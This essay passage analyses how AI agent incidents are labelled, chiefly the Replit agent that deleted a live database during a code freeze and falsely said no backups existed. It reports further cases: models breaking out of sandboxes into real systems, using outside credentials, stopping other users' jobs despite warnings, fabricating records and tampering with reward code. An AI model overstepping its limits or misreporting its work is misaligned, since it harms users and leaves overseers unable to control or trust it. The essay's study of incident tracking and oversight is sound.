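The label matters most in practice when a developer is considering the first remedy for mistakes, which is to make the AI more capable. Shah and colleagues also list improving capability as one of three factors that could together produce deceptive alignment, in which a system knowingly pursues a long-term goal its developers don't want and disempowers people to achieve it. Switching to a stronger model is a good fix if the agent didn't understand its command, but a poor one if it understood and went ahead, because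 the stronger model may be better at getting around the next barrier. Nothing suggests that Lemkin's agent was deceptively aligned, but a developer who routinely classifies ambiguous cases as mistakes will keep choosing the remedy that helps least with the dangerous ones.

So the label makes little difference to how the shared database should be fixed, but it helps in deciding what to do about the agent. A developer who can't decide which label applies should first choose repairs that work under both, then test whether the agent follows a plain instruction to stop, which is easier to determine than what it knew.

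### What the label does to the statistics

The label affects incident statistics mainly through MIT's scheme, because DeepMind's paper and the International AI Safety Report don't include running counts of incidents under their headings. MIT assigns each incident only one subdomain, so a count of cases of AI pursuing its own goals (7.1) leaves out the Replit deletion, which is under 7.3.

According to MIT's incident timeline, the share of reported incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A share can fall because other kinds of incidents increased, even if AI did not become more reliable. The proportion of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year over the same period. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

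Suppose 100 incidents are reported in one year, and 30 are failures of capability. The next year, 200 are reported, including 40 failures of capability and many deepfake scams. The share of capability failures has fallen from 30% to 20%, but their number has risen by a third. The number alone doesn't measure reliability either, because it also depends on how many people use AI and how many report failures to a database that relies on voluntary submissions.

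Someone worried about scheming AI could similarly misread the timeline's rising share of intentional incidents as confirmation. The more likely explanation is that people are using AI to cheat other people, since the share of incidents caused by humans also rose and fraud is usually deliberate. The summary reports the two trends separately, so it doesn't establish that they come from the same incidents.

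Moving a few agent incidents from 7.3 to 7.1 could greatly increase the count in 7.1 but would hardly change the count in 7.3. The table illustrates this with the AI Incident Database's 988 classified incidents. In this hypothetical example, 7.1 starts with five incidents (the totals allow at most eight), and a reviewer moves five agent incidents there from 7.3.

| Subdomain | Before | After | Relative change |
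|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 (25.6%) | 248 (25.1%) | down 2% |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | 5 (0.5%) | 10 (1.0%) | up 100% |

The count of goal-driven incidents has doubled, although the reviewer has no new facts. If all five incidents came from the same year, a chart would show a sudden spike. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the language model that assigns the labels puts every case of an agent disobeying instructions under 7.3 by default, the count for 7.1 could stay near zero even as goal-driven incidents became common.

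The falling share for 7.3 is fairly robust to a few disputed labels, though it doesn't establish what it seems to. The count for 7.1 is too small to support a trend until someone reviews the agent incidents by hand. For that review, a behavioural tag such as "acted against an explicit instruction" would be more useful than either subdomain. If the tag covers any instruction the user gave, including one no longer in the agent's context, a coder could apply it to the Replit deletion from the public evidence.

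### How Anthropic files such actions

Anthropic, whose Claude models ran Lemkin's agent according to The Stack, uses something like that tag in its recent safety documents. Each new model comes with a system card describing its abilities and risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, uses "recklessness" for cases where the model appears to ignore safety constraints that are common sense or explicitly stated. Anthropic adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

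One of its examples resembles the Replit deletion. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation job that was no longer useful. The model also took down every other user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. Under DeepMind's scheme, a coder would have to ask whether the model knew that the other jobs would stop. Under the recklessness category, the case counts whether or not the model knew.

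The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers reckless or destructive actions that a model takes in pursuit of a user's goals. If Anthropic classified the Replit deletion the same way, it would discuss the case alongside deception and sabotage, whereas MIT's published label groups it with ordinary capability failures.

That doesn't mean Anthropic thinks such models have hostile aims. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 per million, and judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at an independent goal. Anthropic separately reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Separating honesty from unauthorised action also makes sense for the Replit case, because the deletion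 and the false recovery claim may have had different causes.

One company can place the same event in different categories. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic published it under the heading of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covered those three incidents and a fourth, and appeared under "Alignment".

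All four happened because a misconfiguration left the models connected to the real internet, although they had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. False information about the surroundings suggests a mistake under DeepMind's definitions. Anthropic assessed the models' alignment anyway, which seems right, since a faulty environment can explain how a model reached a real system but not why it continued once there were signs that the system was real. The same applies to Replit's shared database, which explains how the push reached live data but not why the agent ran a push during a freeze.

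*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports November 2026 results on a related behaviour. In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to isolate a model, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier.

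This is good evidence that developers can reduce unauthorised access. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The test is also closer to the PocketOS deletion than to the Replit one. Lemkin's agent already had access to the database it emptied, and a model that stayed in its sandbox could still run a destructive command there.

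Some parts of a system card that deal with agents don't concern this kind of action. The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary by the blogger known as thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026), has separate entries for alignment risk and "agentic safety". The topics listed with agentic safety include influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. Both involve people with bad intentions. A reader who looked under "agentic safety", the more natural title, for the cases most similar to the Replit deletion could miss them.

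These documents show one company's practice, and other developers may use different categories. But the documents suggest that a developer can track disobedient and destructive actions without first deciding whether each was a mistake or misalignment.

### Whether a small, reversible loss is a warning

Lemkin lost some contact records for about a day. People disagree about whether an event like that is evidence about catastrophic risks from AI or only about one company's product.

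One argument against treating the deletion as a warning is that companies can observe a lost database, repair the product and move on, whereas DeepMind's paper is about harms for which that would be too late. In the same paper, Shah and colleagues point out that industries where errors could be disastrous already take precautions against human mistakes, and they expect those precautions to work against AI mistakes if people keep applying them. Replit's platform had no barrier between an experimental agent and live data, so its failure is poor evidence about a power station with several barriers.

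Selection is also a problem, because the public learned of this deletion from Lemkin's daily posts about his project. Nobody outside Replit knows how many users gave similar instructions to an agent that obeyed them, so the incident can't establish how often agents break a freeze.

On the other side, Shah and colleagues' plan depends on learning from weaker systems. They assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly as developers put in more computing power and research, which lets them test their approach on present models and find its flaws early. If that is right, the behaviour of today's agents should help predict that of somewhat stronger ones. They also describe an experiment which suggests that a small fault in training can lead to a more serious one. Models trained in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to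 tamper with their own code to change their reward.

That experiment is relevant to Lemkin's case only if his agent had learned to game its training. The fabricated records and false test report are the behaviors most likely to have come from such learning. If the agent deleted the data because it lacked information, the experiment is not relevant to the deletion.

Developers' recent conduct gives some support to taking minor events seriously. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was not minor, but it prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find the three cases it reported later that month. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covered much milder behaviour,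 including a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and models that worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and ranked these cases well below the earlier ones, but still published them and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

The recovery of the deleted data is not a strong reason to dismiss the Replit incident. The data was recovered because Replit kept copies, but the agent wrote that no copies existed. If it was acting on that assumption, the possibility of a rollback did not affect its behaviour, and it might have run the same command where the loss would have been permanent.

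The deletion is therefore weak evidence about whether AI systems will develop dangerous goals, but fairly good evidence that a written instruction is an inadequate safeguard for an agent that can destroy data. The second point holds whether the agent misunderstood, forgot or disobeyed the instruction. It would matter in any setting, however serious, where an instruction was the only safeguard against a harmful action.

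A search of many sessions would be more informative than another anecdote. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no further case as serious as the four it already knew about. Replit could run a similar search for sessions in which the agent made a change after the user told it to make none, but doesn't appear to have published one.
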